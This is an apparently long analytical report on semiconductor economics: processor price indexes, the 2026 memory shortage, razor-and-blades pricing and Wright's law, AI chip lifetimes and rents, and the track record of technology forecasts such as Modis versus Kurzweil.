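AI could weaken the economic objection by making research cheaper. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that the industry took more than four decades to increase its number of researchers 18-fold. Once AI systems can do the work of human researchers, their owners could run about 20 times as many copies within hours by moving computers from other tasks.

That argument depends on AI being as capable as the engineers it would replace. The evidence from chip design so far is narrower. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, had removed unneeded bits from an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming Google AI chip. Engineers had already highly optimised the circuit, so the result shows that AI can find improvements they missed. The change saves transistors but doesn't make them smaller or cheaper to manufacture.

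Manufacturing research also needs physical experiments, a constraint that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises for research in general. Sending test wafers through a factory can take months, and running more copies of an AI system doesn't speed up the machines. By Amdahl's law, if half the time needed to develop a process is spent waiting for wafers, doing everything else instantly would only double the pace. Better simulations could ease this limit by reducing the number of test wafers needed, but AI is still likely to speed up chip design sooner than manufacturing.

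### How fast processor prices fell

If progress in chips had slowed, their prices should have fallen more slowly too. But a processor sold today is a different product from one sold five years ago, so economists use quality-adjusted price indexes, which estimate how the price of the same quality changes over time.

Suppose a chip costs $200 this year. Next year it still costs $200, but a new chip with 30% more performance goes on sale at the same price. A matched-model index compares each product's price only with the same product's earlier price, so it shows no change. A hedonic index uses statistics to estimate how price depends on a chip's qualities. If performance is the only quality that matters, the price per unit of performance has fallen by 23%.

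The two methods agree if the old chip's price drops when the new one arrives. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, found that Intel had largely stopped making such cuts. Intel lowered the list price within a year for every desktop processor it introduced in 2000 and 2001, but for only about 60% of those introduced between 2004 and 2009 and about 20% of later ones. The official American index of processor prices used the matched-model method, so Byrne and colleagues concluded that it had missed most of the decline in prices.

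They built a hedonic index based on scores in standard performance tests. Flamm built one from much the same price lists but based it on technical features such as clock speed, number of cores, memory and power use. The table gives the average yearly fall in price. The periods differ slightly, and the official figures are for Flamm's periods.

| Index | Early 2000s | Mid to late 2000s | From about 2010 |
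|---|---|---|---|
| Byrne and colleagues | 42% | 46% | 42% |
| Flamm | 50% | 10% until 2006, then 35% | 3.5% |
| Official index | 47% | 25% until 2006, then 29% | 4% |

If prices fall 42% a year, a given amount of performance costs 11% of its original price after four years, compared with 87% if they fall 3.5% a year.

Flamm argued that test scores alone leave out features that affect what buyers will pay and what a chip costs to make. In a simulated market, leaving out such features exaggerated the fall in price about sevenfold. Flamm also cited Sawyer and So, who added technical features to a price index like the one Byrne and colleagues had built. Sawyer and So's statistical tests clearly supported including the features, which made the measured price declines much smaller.

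Byrne and colleagues had the opposite worry, that a list of technical features might miss some performance gains. Clock speed stopped rising after 2004, but Intel kept improving performance in other ways. Flamm's model also gives each family of chip designs its own price level. If a better family arrives at the old price and older chips don't get cheaper, the new family's price level can absorb much of the improvement, so it doesn't show up as a price cut.

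A rough check suggests that the true rate lies in between. Byrne and colleagues found that the average list price of new processors fell by 11% a year between 2000 and 2013, and that performance rose by 29% a year from 2004. Together, these figures imply that list price per unit of performance fell by about 31% a year. Flamm measured slower performance growth of 17% to 25% a year, which would make the fall 24% to 29%. This calculation assumes that twice the performance is worth twice the price, which isn't true for every buyer, but a fall of only 3.5% is still hard to accept as a measure of what buyers got.

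List prices may also differ from what large customers pay. If Intel had started giving hidden discounts on older chips, shop prices should have fallen further below list prices as chips aged. Flamm tested this with 163 processors and found no significant change after 2006, but the data end in 2010, just before list prices became almost flat.

Even a perfect price index wouldn't measure how fast the technology was improving, because prices also depend on profit margins. From about 2010, Intel set out to raise its margins while its main rival, AMD, was weak, so prices could fall more slowly than costs. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel, two of whom also worked on the index with Byrne, warned against inferring the pace of technology from chip prices, even over fairly long periods.

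### The memory shortage of 2026

Memory is a simpler test because one maker's chips are much like another's. The price of DRAM, the main working memory of computers, fell by more than 40% a year between 1974 and 1985. A Bank of Korea index of export prices fell by 38% a year between 2005 and 2011, then rose by about 2% a year until the end of 2016. Flamm took this as evidence of slower progress, and the memory maker Micron told investors at the time that further shrinking had become difficult.

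The price rises of 2026 were much steeper. At the start of the year, the research firm TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise by more than half in one quarter. Makers had moved production to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that sits beside AI chips. Micron estimates that high-bandwidth memory needs about three times as much wafer area as ordinary DRAM to store the same amount of data.

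Profits help to distinguish a shortage from a lasting rise in costs. Samsung's operating profit roughly tripled between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, largely because of memory. If memory had become more expensive to make, higher prices would mostly have covered the extra cost. The cost of making the same chip also could not have risen by half in three months. A shortage caused the price jump, and earlier shortages have ended abruptly. The contract price of a common DRAM chip fell by about two-thirds between September 2018 and the end of 2019.

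A shortage can still last for years because makers need time to add capacity. Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* puts the time to build a factory at three to five years. When the shortage ends, prices should fall back towards the cost of production. That cost was already falling more slowly before AI companies began buying so much memory, so a return to the 1970s rate of decline would require a new way of making memory.

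### Jensen Huang and Intel

In September 2022 Nvidia announced its RTX 4080 graphics card at a starting price of $899, up from $699 for the previous version. When reporters asked about the higher prices, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Moore's law was dead. He said wafers had become much more expensive and buyers could no longer expect twice the performance for the same money every year and a half.

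Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, replied within days that Moore's law was "alive and well". He expected the number of transistors in a package to rise from about 100 billion to a trillion by 2030. That would be a doubling every 2.4 years, somewhat slower than Moore's law, and the forecast did not cover the cost of each transistor. By late 2023 he put the doubling time at closer to three years.

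Huang and Gelsinger both had a commercial interest in their claims. Huang was defending a price increase, and Nvidia's business depends on customers believing that better designs and software matter more than cheaper transistors. Gelsinger was spending heavily on new factories and wanted investors, governments and outside customers to help pay for them.

Huang's complaint about wafers fits the evidence on transistor costs, but his claim about performance was too broad. At the growth rate Epoch AI found, the performance per dollar of AI chips doubles about every 21 months, which is close to the 18-month schedule Huang said was over.

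## Market evidence: whether progress depends on repeated sales, as razor pricing does

Nvidia funds the design of its next chip with sales of its current one, much as a razor company depends on customers who keep buying blades. The published razor comparison is about the number of blades on a razor, but a critic could also reasonably ask whether chips would keep improving if customers stopped buying new ones.

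### How razor-and-blades pricing works

Razor-and-blades pricing needs a low-priced durable item, a consumable with a high profit margin, and something that stops customers from buying the consumable elsewhere. The law professor Randal Picker explains why this last condition matters in *The Razors-and-Blades Myth(s)* (2011). Suppose a razor lasts six years and its owner uses one pack of blades a year. Gillette's early list prices were $5 for a razor with its first pack and $1 for each later pack, or $10 over six years. A free razor with packs at $1.67 would also bring in about $10. But a customer who switched brands after one year would have paid Gillette $5 under the early prices and only $1.67 with the free razor.

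A free handle does not keep a customer, because a rival can offer another free handle. If handles lose money, a company would do better to sell only blades and let its rivals give away the handles.

Picker found that Gillette, which is famous for inventing this strategy, did nearly the opposite when it had the best chance to use it. Its 1904 patents covered the razor, the blade and the combination of the two, so until 1921 it could stop other firms from selling blades for its razors. Throughout those years Gillette kept the list price of its razor at $5, about a third of the average weekly industrial wage, and threatened to prosecute dealers who charged less. Its competitors sold the cheap razors, and in 1906 an Ever-Ready or Gem Junior with seven blades cost $1. Gillette couldn't charge very much for blades either, because men were used to sharpening their own and could go back to doing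 so.

Gillette cut the price of its old-style razor only when the patents expired and other firms could sell blades that fitted it. In 1922 it gave razors away with Wrigley's chewing gum. Its profits rose even without patent protection, which Picker finds somewhat mysterious.

Gillette relied on repeated sales of blades, whatever it charged for the handle. In a 1906 memorandum quoted by Picker, the company praised "the almost endless chain of blade consumption". Repeated sales are the part of the comparison that could apply to chips, since a cheap handle has no obvious counterpart.

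### How sales growth can produce an exponential

A link between sales and progress has some support in the history of manufacturing. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, observed that the cost of an aeroplane fell by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubled. In symbols, Wright's law is

c = a × Q^(−w)

where c is the cost of one unit, Q is the number made so far, and a and w are constants. If each doubling of Q cuts the cost by 20%, then 2^(−w) = 0.8 and w is about 0.32.

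Wright's law contains no dates, while Moore's law contains nothing else. Berleant, Kodali and colleagues (2021), in *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space*, credit a 1979 paper by Sahal with showing that the two laws make the same predictions when production grows exponentially. Suppose yearly output grows by a fraction g each year. After the first few years, the running total also grows by about g a year, because it is a sum of terms that each grow at that rate. Replacing Q with a quantity proportional to (1 + g)^t gives

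c(t) = c₀ × (1 + g)^(−wt)

which is an exponential decline in time. With w at 0.32, output growth of 40% a year cuts the cost by about 10% a year and halves it in 6.4 years. Output growth of 10% a year cuts the cost by only 3% a year, and halving it takes almost 23 years.

Real sales rise and fall, but the relation still holds because total production to date smooths out good and bad years. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) confirms in historical data that the rate of cost decline divided by the growth rate of total production gives w, as Sahal's result requires.

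The derivation also shows what would happen if sales held steady. After a long period of 40% growth, the running total equals about three and a half years of current output. If output then stays constant, the total takes three and a half years to double, seven more to double again, and another fourteen to double a third time. Cost would fall by 35% over the first ten years, compared with 66% if growth had continued. So if Wright's law governs chips, steady sales keep costs falling, but ever more slowly, and costs fall exponentially only if sales grow exponentially. A razor company doesn't need such growth, since it can earn the same profit on the same blades every year.

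### Whether sales cause the improvement

A firm's costs can fit Wright's law perfectly even if the firm learns nothing from making more units. Suppose discoveries elsewhere cut its costs by 10% a year, and customers respond to each year's price cut by buying 37% more. A plot of cost against total output would then show a fall of about 21% per doubling, even though the outside discoveries caused all of it. William Nordhaus, in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, warned that this kind of confusion generally makes estimates of learning too high.

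Economists can't easily use ordinary data to separate the effect of cumulative output on costs from the effect of time. When production grows exponentially, the logarithm of cumulative output rises in a nearly straight line over time, so statistical tests can't separate the two effects.

In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) studied American military production in the Second World War, when demand depended on the battlefield rather than on price. Ford started building its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September, and had cut production sharply by the next spring. The hours of labour per car kept falling, which suggests that accumulated experience mattered more than the current rate of output. Across ships, aircraft, vehicles and more than 500 other military products, Lafond and colleagues attributed about half of the fall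 in costs to experience and half to a trend that continued regardless of experience, though the effect of experience varied widely between products.

If that even split held for chips, the 10% yearly decline in Sahal's example would shrink to about 5% without further experience. But unlike with armoured cars, much of the progress in chips comes from replacing one product with another, and practice doesn't always carry over. Lafond and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Irwin and Klenow, who found that experience with one generation of memory chips helped with the next in only two of seven cases. Sales probably contribute to new generations more by funding research and factories than by providing practice.

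### The sales–improvement cycle

*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) describes a sales–improvement cycle. Early customers buy an expensive product, and their money pays for a better one, which attracts more customers and funds the next improvement. In most industries this cycle soon winds down because the product becomes too hard to improve or the market fills up. It lasted for decades in general-purpose processors because people kept finding new uses for computers. Intel alone spent $183 billion on research and factories in ten years.

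The cycle can also run backwards. Slower progress gives customers less reason to buy, and weaker sales leave less money for the next improvement. Thompson and Spanuth argue that this has begun for general-purpose processors. Intel's chief executive said in 2016 that people were replacing their PCs every five to six years instead of every four. If the number of PCs in use stays the same, a change from 4 to 5.5 years lowers yearly sales by 27%. Americans replaced their smartphones every 23 months in 2014 and every 31 months in 2018, which lowers yearly sales by 26% on the same assumption.

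Customers can also switch from general-purpose chips to specialised ones, which do fewer kinds of work but do them faster. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common type, and most AI runs on them. Suppose a specialised chip is twice as fast as a general-purpose one. General-purpose chips would catch up in less than two years if they improved by 48% a year, but would take nine years at 8%. Thompson and Spanuth used these two growth rates to estimate how many specialised chips a customer would need to justify the cost of designing one.

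| Speed advantage of the specialised chip | Chips needed at 48% yearly progress | Chips needed at 8% yearly progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | about 1,000,000 | 81,000 |
| 100 times | about 83,000 | 15,000 |

A slowdown in general-purpose chips therefore drives away some of the customers whose spending would have helped fix it. Those with large, regular workloads move to specialized chips, which Thompson and Spanuth call the "fast lane", while databases and many smaller users stay on general-purpose chips.

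In a 2018 working paper, Thompson and Spanuth compare processors with electric motors. In 1917 a sewing machine with a built-in motor cost $35, more than a quarter of an average household's monthly income. The Hamilton-Beach Company sold a universal home motor for $11.50 that could drive several appliances. Such motors did not improve as fast as processors did, and manufacturers now build a different motor into each appliance. If universal motors had improved that fast, one model might have ended up in every kitchen device.

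The size of the slowdown is the weakest part of the argument. The fall in yearly progress from 48% to 8% comes from the official American price index for processors, and Byrne and colleagues concluded that this index had missed most of the later decline in prices. With a milder slowdown, fewer customers would gain from switching. The longer replacement times don't depend on the index, but slower progress in processors may not have caused them. Computer owners, like the owners of large iPods, may simply have had machines that were good enough.

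Thompson and Spanuth also calculated that if factory costs and chip sales kept growing at their past rates, the market would support only one leading manufacturer sometime between 2026 and 2032. They meant this to prove that the trends couldn't last, not to forecast what would happen. Three established companies still make leading logic chips in 2026, partly because AI chip sales have brought in far more money than the old sales trend implied.

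### Whether AI has restarted the cycle

The history of GPUs looks much like the early part of the cycle. Video games provided the market for these chips for years before AI did. When Nvidia first reported its data-centre sales separately, for the first quarter of its 2015 financial year, they were only $57 million, according to The Next Platform's *Nvidia Research*. Those sales have since grown enormously. By Epoch AI's figures, the performance per dollar of AI chips is improving at almost the same pace that Thompson and Spanuth give for general-purpose processors in their period of fastest improvement.

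Nvidia also releases new designs more often than it used to. It had introduced one about every two years, with Ampere in 2020, Hopper in 2022 and Blackwell in 2024. Techyes reports that Jensen Huang told investors in May 2024, "We're on a one-year rhythm". That fits the idea that higher sales pay for faster development. But a company can release chips twice as often and improve each one half as much, so the schedule alone doesn't show that progress has sped up.

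Here too, cause and effect are hard to separate, because better AI programs could have raised the sales of chips that were going to improve anyway. Progress still almost certainly depends partly on sales, since nobody could pay for today's factories and design teams out of sales of $57 million a quarter. There is therefore good evidence that AI demand has restarted the cycle for specialised chips, but much weaker evidence of how much faster they improve because of it.

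Other kinds of computing may gain less. AI companies help to pay for manufacturing processes that makers of ordinary processors also use, so AI spending can help ordinary processors improve. But AI companies also compete for the same supplies, and in 2026 their demand for memory made ordinary computers more expensive. The market for specialised chips may also split. Thompson and Spanuth noted that Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Alibaba were among the first to invest in specialised chips of their own, and Nvidia sells fewer chips when customers design their own.

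### Why a chip is not a blade

A razor blade becomes blunt and its owner has to buy another, whereas a chip does the same work on its thousandth day as on its first. The only thing a chip uses up in large amounts is electricity, which Nvidia doesn't sell. Nvidia also makes its profit on the chip itself, rather than selling it at a loss in the hope of profit later.

The chip market most resembles razor pricing in how it ties customers to one maker. Programmers write AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, and a customer who switches to another maker may have to rewrite it. Picker contrasts razor blades with video games. Used blades are worthless, so a shaver loses nothing by changing brands, but an Xbox owner who changes to a PlayStation loses a library of games that still work. Like that library, CUDA programs give customers a reason to stay with the same maker when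 they next buy a chip, but they don't give them a reason to buy one sooner.

In 1972, the economist Ronald Coase described how a company that is the only seller of a durable product competes with its own later sales. Suppose only one company makes a chip that never wears out and costs $10,000 to produce. A hundred customers would pay up to $40,000 for it, and another hundred would pay up to $20,000. The company would like to charge $40,000, but once the first hundred have bought, it can earn more only by lowering the price to $20,000 for the rest. Customers who expect this will wait, so the company may never get $40,000 from anyone.

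A company can keep earning money from a durable product by renting it out, making it wear out sooner, or selling a consumable that goes with it, as razor makers do with blades. It can also make a new version so much better that owners want to replace the old one, as chipmakers have mostly done. *Moore's Law and the Semiconductor Industry* presents a model in which faster technical change makes each chip's price fall faster and shortens its working life, whether the makers compete or one has a monopoly. In the model, faster progress also raises the starting prices of new chips.

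Chip sales therefore depend on progress more than blade sales do. Gillette could have sold the same blade for decades, but a chipmaker whose new chips are no better than its old ones has little to offer a customer who already owns enough. Chip sales also fund the progress that brings in many of the later sales.

Customers will pay Nvidia less for this year's chip if they expect next year's to make it nearly worthless. Webull's *Nvidia Wants Customers to Buy New AI Chips* reports that Nvidia has responded by increasingly presenting its chips as long-lived infrastructure that earns money throughout its life, though it still tries to persuade its largest customers to upgrade with every generation.

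### How long AI chips last

By a rough calculation based on cost alone, replacing a working H100 makes sense once a new chip with the same price and power use does 11 times as much work. An H100 costs about $30,000, plus $600 a year for electricity. With the price spread over five years, the new chip costs $6,600 a year to own and run, while the old one costs only $600 because its owner has already paid for it. If performance per dollar grows by 49% a year, an 11-fold improvement takes six years. The calculation leaves out buildings and staff, and an owner who can't get more electricity may want to replace chips earlier, since a more efficient chip does more work with the same supply.

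Cloud companies, which rent out computers over the internet, have kept chips somewhat longer than that. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that Google Cloud shut down its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after their launch. Microsoft's cloud service retired the V100 after eight years, and both companies retired the K80 after about seven. The chips still worked in every case. Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from a new version of CUDA in August 2025, also after eight years. Nvidia can shorten a chip's useful life by ending software support, but eight years of support doesn't suggest that it has tried hard to do so.

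Physical failures are rare too. At NCSA, an American supercomputing centre, staff replaced six of 1,056 chips, over about two and a half years for the older ones and five months for the H100s. That is well under 1% a year, though six replacements are too few for a precise rate. The often-quoted failure rate of 9% a year comes from an AI training run at Meta on 16,384 chips, which faults in the GPUs or their memory interrupted 220 times in 54 days. Zeoli points out that these were interruptions, and most memory faults need only a restart.

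Still, a chip can work perfectly and be worth very little. The investor Michael Burry has accused the largest technology companies of assuming that their chips stay useful for too long, which lowers the yearly expense they report as depreciation. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip. If the company expects the chip to last four years, it reports an expense of $10,000 a year. If it expects the same chip to last eight years, it reports $5,000 a year and a higher profit. Burry estimates that the companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

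Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, replied that chips sold six years earlier were still fully in use, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. HardverFokusz.hu's *A GPU már nem amortizálódik, hanem felértékelődik* (2026) reports that Huang has since said that a GPU lasts eight years or more. Neither side is neutral, since Burry is known for betting against companies and Nvidia sells the chips.

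Rajgopal argues that the fact that old chips still work doesn't settle the dispute, because a chip has several values. Its book value is what the company paid, less depreciation. Its value in use is what it will earn inside the business, and its exit value is what a buyer would pay for it today. Its replacement value is the cost of buying the same computing power new. When computing gets cheaper quickly, the replacement value can fall far below the book value even though the chip runs as well as ever. Zeoli adds that a GPU earns much of its money early in its life, while companies usually spread its cost evenly over the chip's life. Burry could therefore be right that companies report too little expense in the early years, even if the chips last eight years.

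### What older chips earned in 2026

Rents for Nvidia's H100 chip have risen even as newer chips arrive. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by SemiAnalysis, reports that until late 2025 most people in the industry expected them to fall steeply as Nvidia delivered its Blackwell chips. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour in early September 2026, 22% more than a month before. At that rate, an H100 rented around the clock would bring in about $28,700 a year, nearly as much as one cost new in 2023.

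The B200, a Blackwell chip, rented for $6.75 an hour, and the older H100 rented for about half as much. The H100 has 38% as many transistors as the B200, so renters were paying roughly in proportion to the computing they got. They were not treating the older chip as obsolete, the way people treat an old phone.

Long contracts and resale prices also suggest that AI chips hold their value. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, signed a contract for Nvidia's A100 that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch. Tom's Hardware also reports that CoreWeave rented a batch of H100s to a new customer at 95% of the original rent. An index of used GPU prices from the reseller Barkr rose from 100 in July 2024 to 118 in March 2026. By October, B200s were selling for 158% of their original price, according to HardverFokusz.hu.

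Used goods rarely sell for more than new ones unless buyers can't get new ones, so 2026 prices reflect both the usefulness of old chips and a shortage that could end. 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) reports that by late November, H100 rents had risen nearly 60% in a year, while Nvidia's shares had lost almost half their value since October. Some analysts attributed the higher rents to tighter credit, presumably because companies that can't borrow to buy chips have to rent them.

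The latest signs are mixed. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply at the end of November. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that in the same week, rents fell by 5.7% for the B300, a newer Blackwell chip, but rose by 4.7% for the B200 and also rose for the H100 and H200. One week's prices aren't enough to tell whether the shortage is over, but they are evidence against the idea that each new generation quickly makes the last one worthless.

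Long-lasting chips benefit their owners but pose a risk to the sales–improvement cycle. Suppose chip sales grow by 50% a year and every chip works for eight years. Only about 4% of this year's sales replace old chips, and the rest add to the total number in use. If customers then decided they had enough computing and bought only replacements, next year's sales would fall by 94%. If chips lasted three years, sales would fall by 56%. A razor company would lose little revenue in the same position, because customers who have enough razors still need blades.

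In practice, customers wouldn't all stop at once, and some would replace old chips early to get better ones. But the cycle is still vulnerable because, as long as old chips remain useful, most sales depend on customers wanting more computing each year than the year before. If demand levelled off, research funding could fall severely, even if chips had reached no technical limit and people used as much computing as before.

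### Products that fit the comparison better

Printer pricing is much closer to razor pricing than chip pricing is. Makers often sell the printer at or below cost, earn their profit on ink, and try hard to stop other companies' cartridges from working. strategy+business' *Is the End Looming for Razor and Blades Pricing* gives games consoles, mobile phones with monthly plans, and subscription services as further examples.

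Razor pricing is less profitable when other companies can sell the blades, as happened with Atari's 2600 console. Atari sold the console at cost and relied on games for its profit. It lost much of that profit when several of its programmers left to found Activision and sold their own games for the 2600. Lawsuits failed to stop them, and Atari's later consoles included measures to block unlicensed games.

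Razor pricing fits paid AI services better than it fits the chips they run on. *The Razor Blade Model?*, a blog post by a former employee of Picker's, argues that companies have reinvented razor-and-blades pricing by renting out software and computing over the internet. An AI company can offer a chatbot free and charge for heavier use. Each answer takes new computing time, so the customer has to pay again for the next one.

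| Product | Durable item | What customers keep buying | What discourages switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillette razor, 1904–1921 | Razor at a high price | Blades | Patents and the price of another razor |
| Printer | Printer, often at or below cost | Ink | Cartridges that fit only one maker's printers |
| Games console | Console, often below cost | Games | Games that won't run on other consoles |
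| AI chip | Chip at a large profit | More or better chips | Software written for one maker's chips |
| Paid AI service | Free or cheap access | Computing time | Stored work and software built around the service |

AI services tie customers only weakly to one seller. A business that pays per request can often send its next request to a competitor, much as someone with a free razor could switch to another razor. The tie is stronger when customers store their work with one company or build their own software around its service.

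The owners of these services also solve Coase's problem as he suggested, by renting out a durable machine instead of selling it. Monthly payments provide a steady income from chips that may last eight years. That income can pay for new chips even when the old ones don't need replacing, but the owners will buy them only if more or cheaper computing would bring in more money.

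## Forecasting records: how extrapolations and predicted endings have fared

Past forecasts give some idea of how far to trust a prediction that chips will keep improving. Sales and costs help explain the improvement, but they don't show how reliable such a prediction is. The fairest way to score past forecasts is a hindcast, in which researchers hide the later part of an old record, forecast it from the earlier part, and compare the forecast with the hidden data.

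### Hindcasts of 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran hindcasts on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and hard disks to beer, milk and industrial chemicals. They used a generalised Moore's law in which each technology's cost falls exponentially at its own rate. They modelled cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

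Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change in y (the drift), and n is a random shock. For transistors μ is −0.50, so the price fell by about 39% in a typical year, and the shocks have a standard deviation of 0.24.

People usually extend a trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of cost, which assumes that costs return to the line after an unusual year. In a random walk, a bad year leaves all later costs higher than they would have been, so the forecast starts from the latest cost instead of from the line. Farmer and Lafond found that random-walk forecasts were better on average, especially over short periods.

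The forecasts go wrong for two reasons. New shocks pile up each year, and the estimate of the drift is slightly off, an error that repeats every year. If s is the standard deviation of the shocks, τ the number of years ahead and m the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift, the variance of the error is

s² × (τ + τ²/m)

The table gives the typical error as a multiple of s.

| Years ahead | Drift estimated from 5 past changes | Drift estimated from 16 past changes |
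|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.7 |

Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead, each from six years of costs. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, apparently because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Once the model allowed for this, it matched both the size and the spread of the errors. Forecasts also improved when they used more past data, as they should if the drift stays fairly constant.

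With these corrections and all 38 years of transistor prices, a ten-year forecast would typically miss by a factor of 3.2 and a twenty-year forecast by a factor of 6.1. These errors are large, but transistor prices fell so fast that a factor of 6.1 represents only 3.6 years of progress. If the drift stays the same, extrapolation can therefore predict to within a few years when computing will reach a given price, which is what Moravec and Kurzweil wanted to know.

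McCabe's list includes the complaint that extrapolating graphs proves nothing. This is therefore too strong, since extrapolation gives useful forecasts with errors of a known size. Expert forecasts, the obvious alternative, can also be badly wrong. Farmer and Lafond note that American forecasts of the cost of nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

However, their choice of technologies favours extrapolation. They started with 66 and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity. They judged this from each technology's whole record, including the years they then forecast. A real forecaster can't know in advance which technologies will keep improving. Even in this favourable sample, progress more than 11 years ahead tended to be slightly slower than forecast. The tests also stopped at 20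 years, so they give little support to a forecast for 2075.

### Forecasting from the date or from production

Wright's law bases forecasts on cumulative production, while Moore's law bases them on the date. Nagy and colleagues compared the two in 2013. According to their abstract, as quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), Wright's law gave the best forecasts and Moore's law was "not far behind".

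*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* repeated the comparison with 51 products and technologies. The two methods usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts, even though the test favored Wright's law by using the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would have to guess. The similar errors fit Sahal's result, because cumulative production tends to follow a smooth exponential. Production figures improve a forecast mainly when output grows unevenly, because the uneven growth makes it easier to measure how strongly cost responds to experience.

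A forecaster can therefore extend a cost curve without first settling whether sales cause the progress, as long as sales keep growing at their usual pace. If AI companies suddenly stopped buying more chips, forecasts based on the date would differ from those based on cumulative production, and the date-based forecasts would be too optimistic if Wright's law describes a real cause. Some evidence suggests that it doesn't always. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Magee and others, who measured experience by patents per year and found that costs fell exponentially even where patenting did not grow exponentially.

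### Why early data don't reveal a ceiling

Hindcasts can show that a trend usually continues, but they can't show whether a particular trend is approaching a ceiling. On a logistic curve with ceiling K, the growth rate at any moment is

r × (1 − x/K)

where r is the initial rate and x is the level reached so far. The next table assumes that the quantity doubles every two years at the start.

| Share of ceiling reached | Growth rate compared with the start | Doubling time at that rate | Years until half the ceiling |
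|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 2.02 years | 13.3 |
| 10% | 90% | 2.2 years | 6.3 |
| 25% | 75% | 2.7 years | 3.2 |
| 50% | 50% | 4 years | 0 |

Ordinary fluctuations easily hide the early part of this slowdown. Suppose transistors per dollar followed a logistic curve, with the growth rate and yearly shocks that Farmer and Lafond measured for transistor prices. At 10% of the ceiling, the annual growth rate would have fallen by 0.05 on the logarithmic scale, about a fifth of a typical shock. An analyst would need 23 years of data at the slower rate to reduce the uncertainty in the estimated growth rate to the size of the slowdown, but the curve would go from 10% to 50% of its ceiling in 4.4 years.

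Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) showed in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that early data from S-shaped curves generally contain a lot of information about the growth rate but very little about the ceiling. They simulated an epidemic and fitted a new logistic curve each time more cases arrived. Until the real turning point came, the fitted curves kept placing it close to the date of the forecast.

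Even perfect data can't always show where growth will level off. Sandberg and colleagues describe a curve that grows exactly exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling and then slows down, so measurements taken before that point are the same whatever the ceiling is.

Forecasters have also predicted too early an end to growth on important questions. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American oil production would peak around 1970. It did, but shale drilling carried production past that record decades later. He also predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and it kept rising. In July 2020 a peer-reviewed paper put the eventual number of COVID-19 infections worldwide at 14.12 million. Sandberg and colleagues report that there had been at least ten times as many by September 2021.

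### Modis against Kurzweil

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis tried to estimate the ceiling for computing. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he accused Kurzweil of mistaking the early parts of logistic curves for exponentials. Kurzweil had described several trends as near the "knee" of the curve, where growth begins to look explosive. Modis looked at world population, American oil production and Moore's law, and judged that the knee comes at 3% to 28% of the ceiling. A trend at its knee would then have less than a hundredfold left to grow.

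In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) narrowed the range to 7–13% of the ceiling, which leaves at most 14-fold growth. He added that most readers would notice the difference between a logistic curve and an exponential by the 13% point, when the two are 15% apart.

The weak part of this argument is its reliance on a knee, which an exponential curve does not have. Modis himself showed this by drawing the same curve at four scales, which moved the apparent knee from time 70 to time 7. His figure for population similarly depends on when the population explosion is taken to have begun. It is 28% for a start around 1950 and 8% for a start around the mid-1600s. His case for Moore's law is circular, because he calculated how close chips were to their ceiling by assuming that only a few generations remained.

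Modis's forecasts have a mixed record. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a processor to grow less than eightfold over three more generations and reach a ceiling by the late 2020s. Intel's largest processor that year, Poulson, had 3.1 billion, so the ceiling would be below 25 billion. Each of the two pieces of silicon in Apple's M3 Ultra of 2025 has 92 billion. Modis also thought that internet use had reached its ceiling at 72% of Americans and would not rise much above 67% in the European Union. It has since passed 90% in both. But he used a logistic curve fitted to American deaths from AIDS up to 1988 to predict, correctly, that they would level off at a little over 2% of all deaths in the 1990s.

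Kurzweil replied, in a comment published with Modis's chapter, that his book had already made the point about S-curves. He argued that each computing technology levels off but another takes over, so price-performance keeps growing exponentially, and that transistors per chip measure only one of these technologies. In *One Half an Argument*, an earlier reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, he had explained that successors appear because the pressure to find a new technology rises as the limits of the old one become apparent.

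Modis also argued in reply that a series of S-curves can itself form a larger S-curve. Chemists, for example, discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, until none were left. Kurzweil dismissed the idea as irrelevant, though he agreed that physics sets a final ceiling, which he put at trillions of times the present level. They therefore disagreed about how high the ceiling is and whether new technologies will keep arriving, and fitting a curve can't settle either question.

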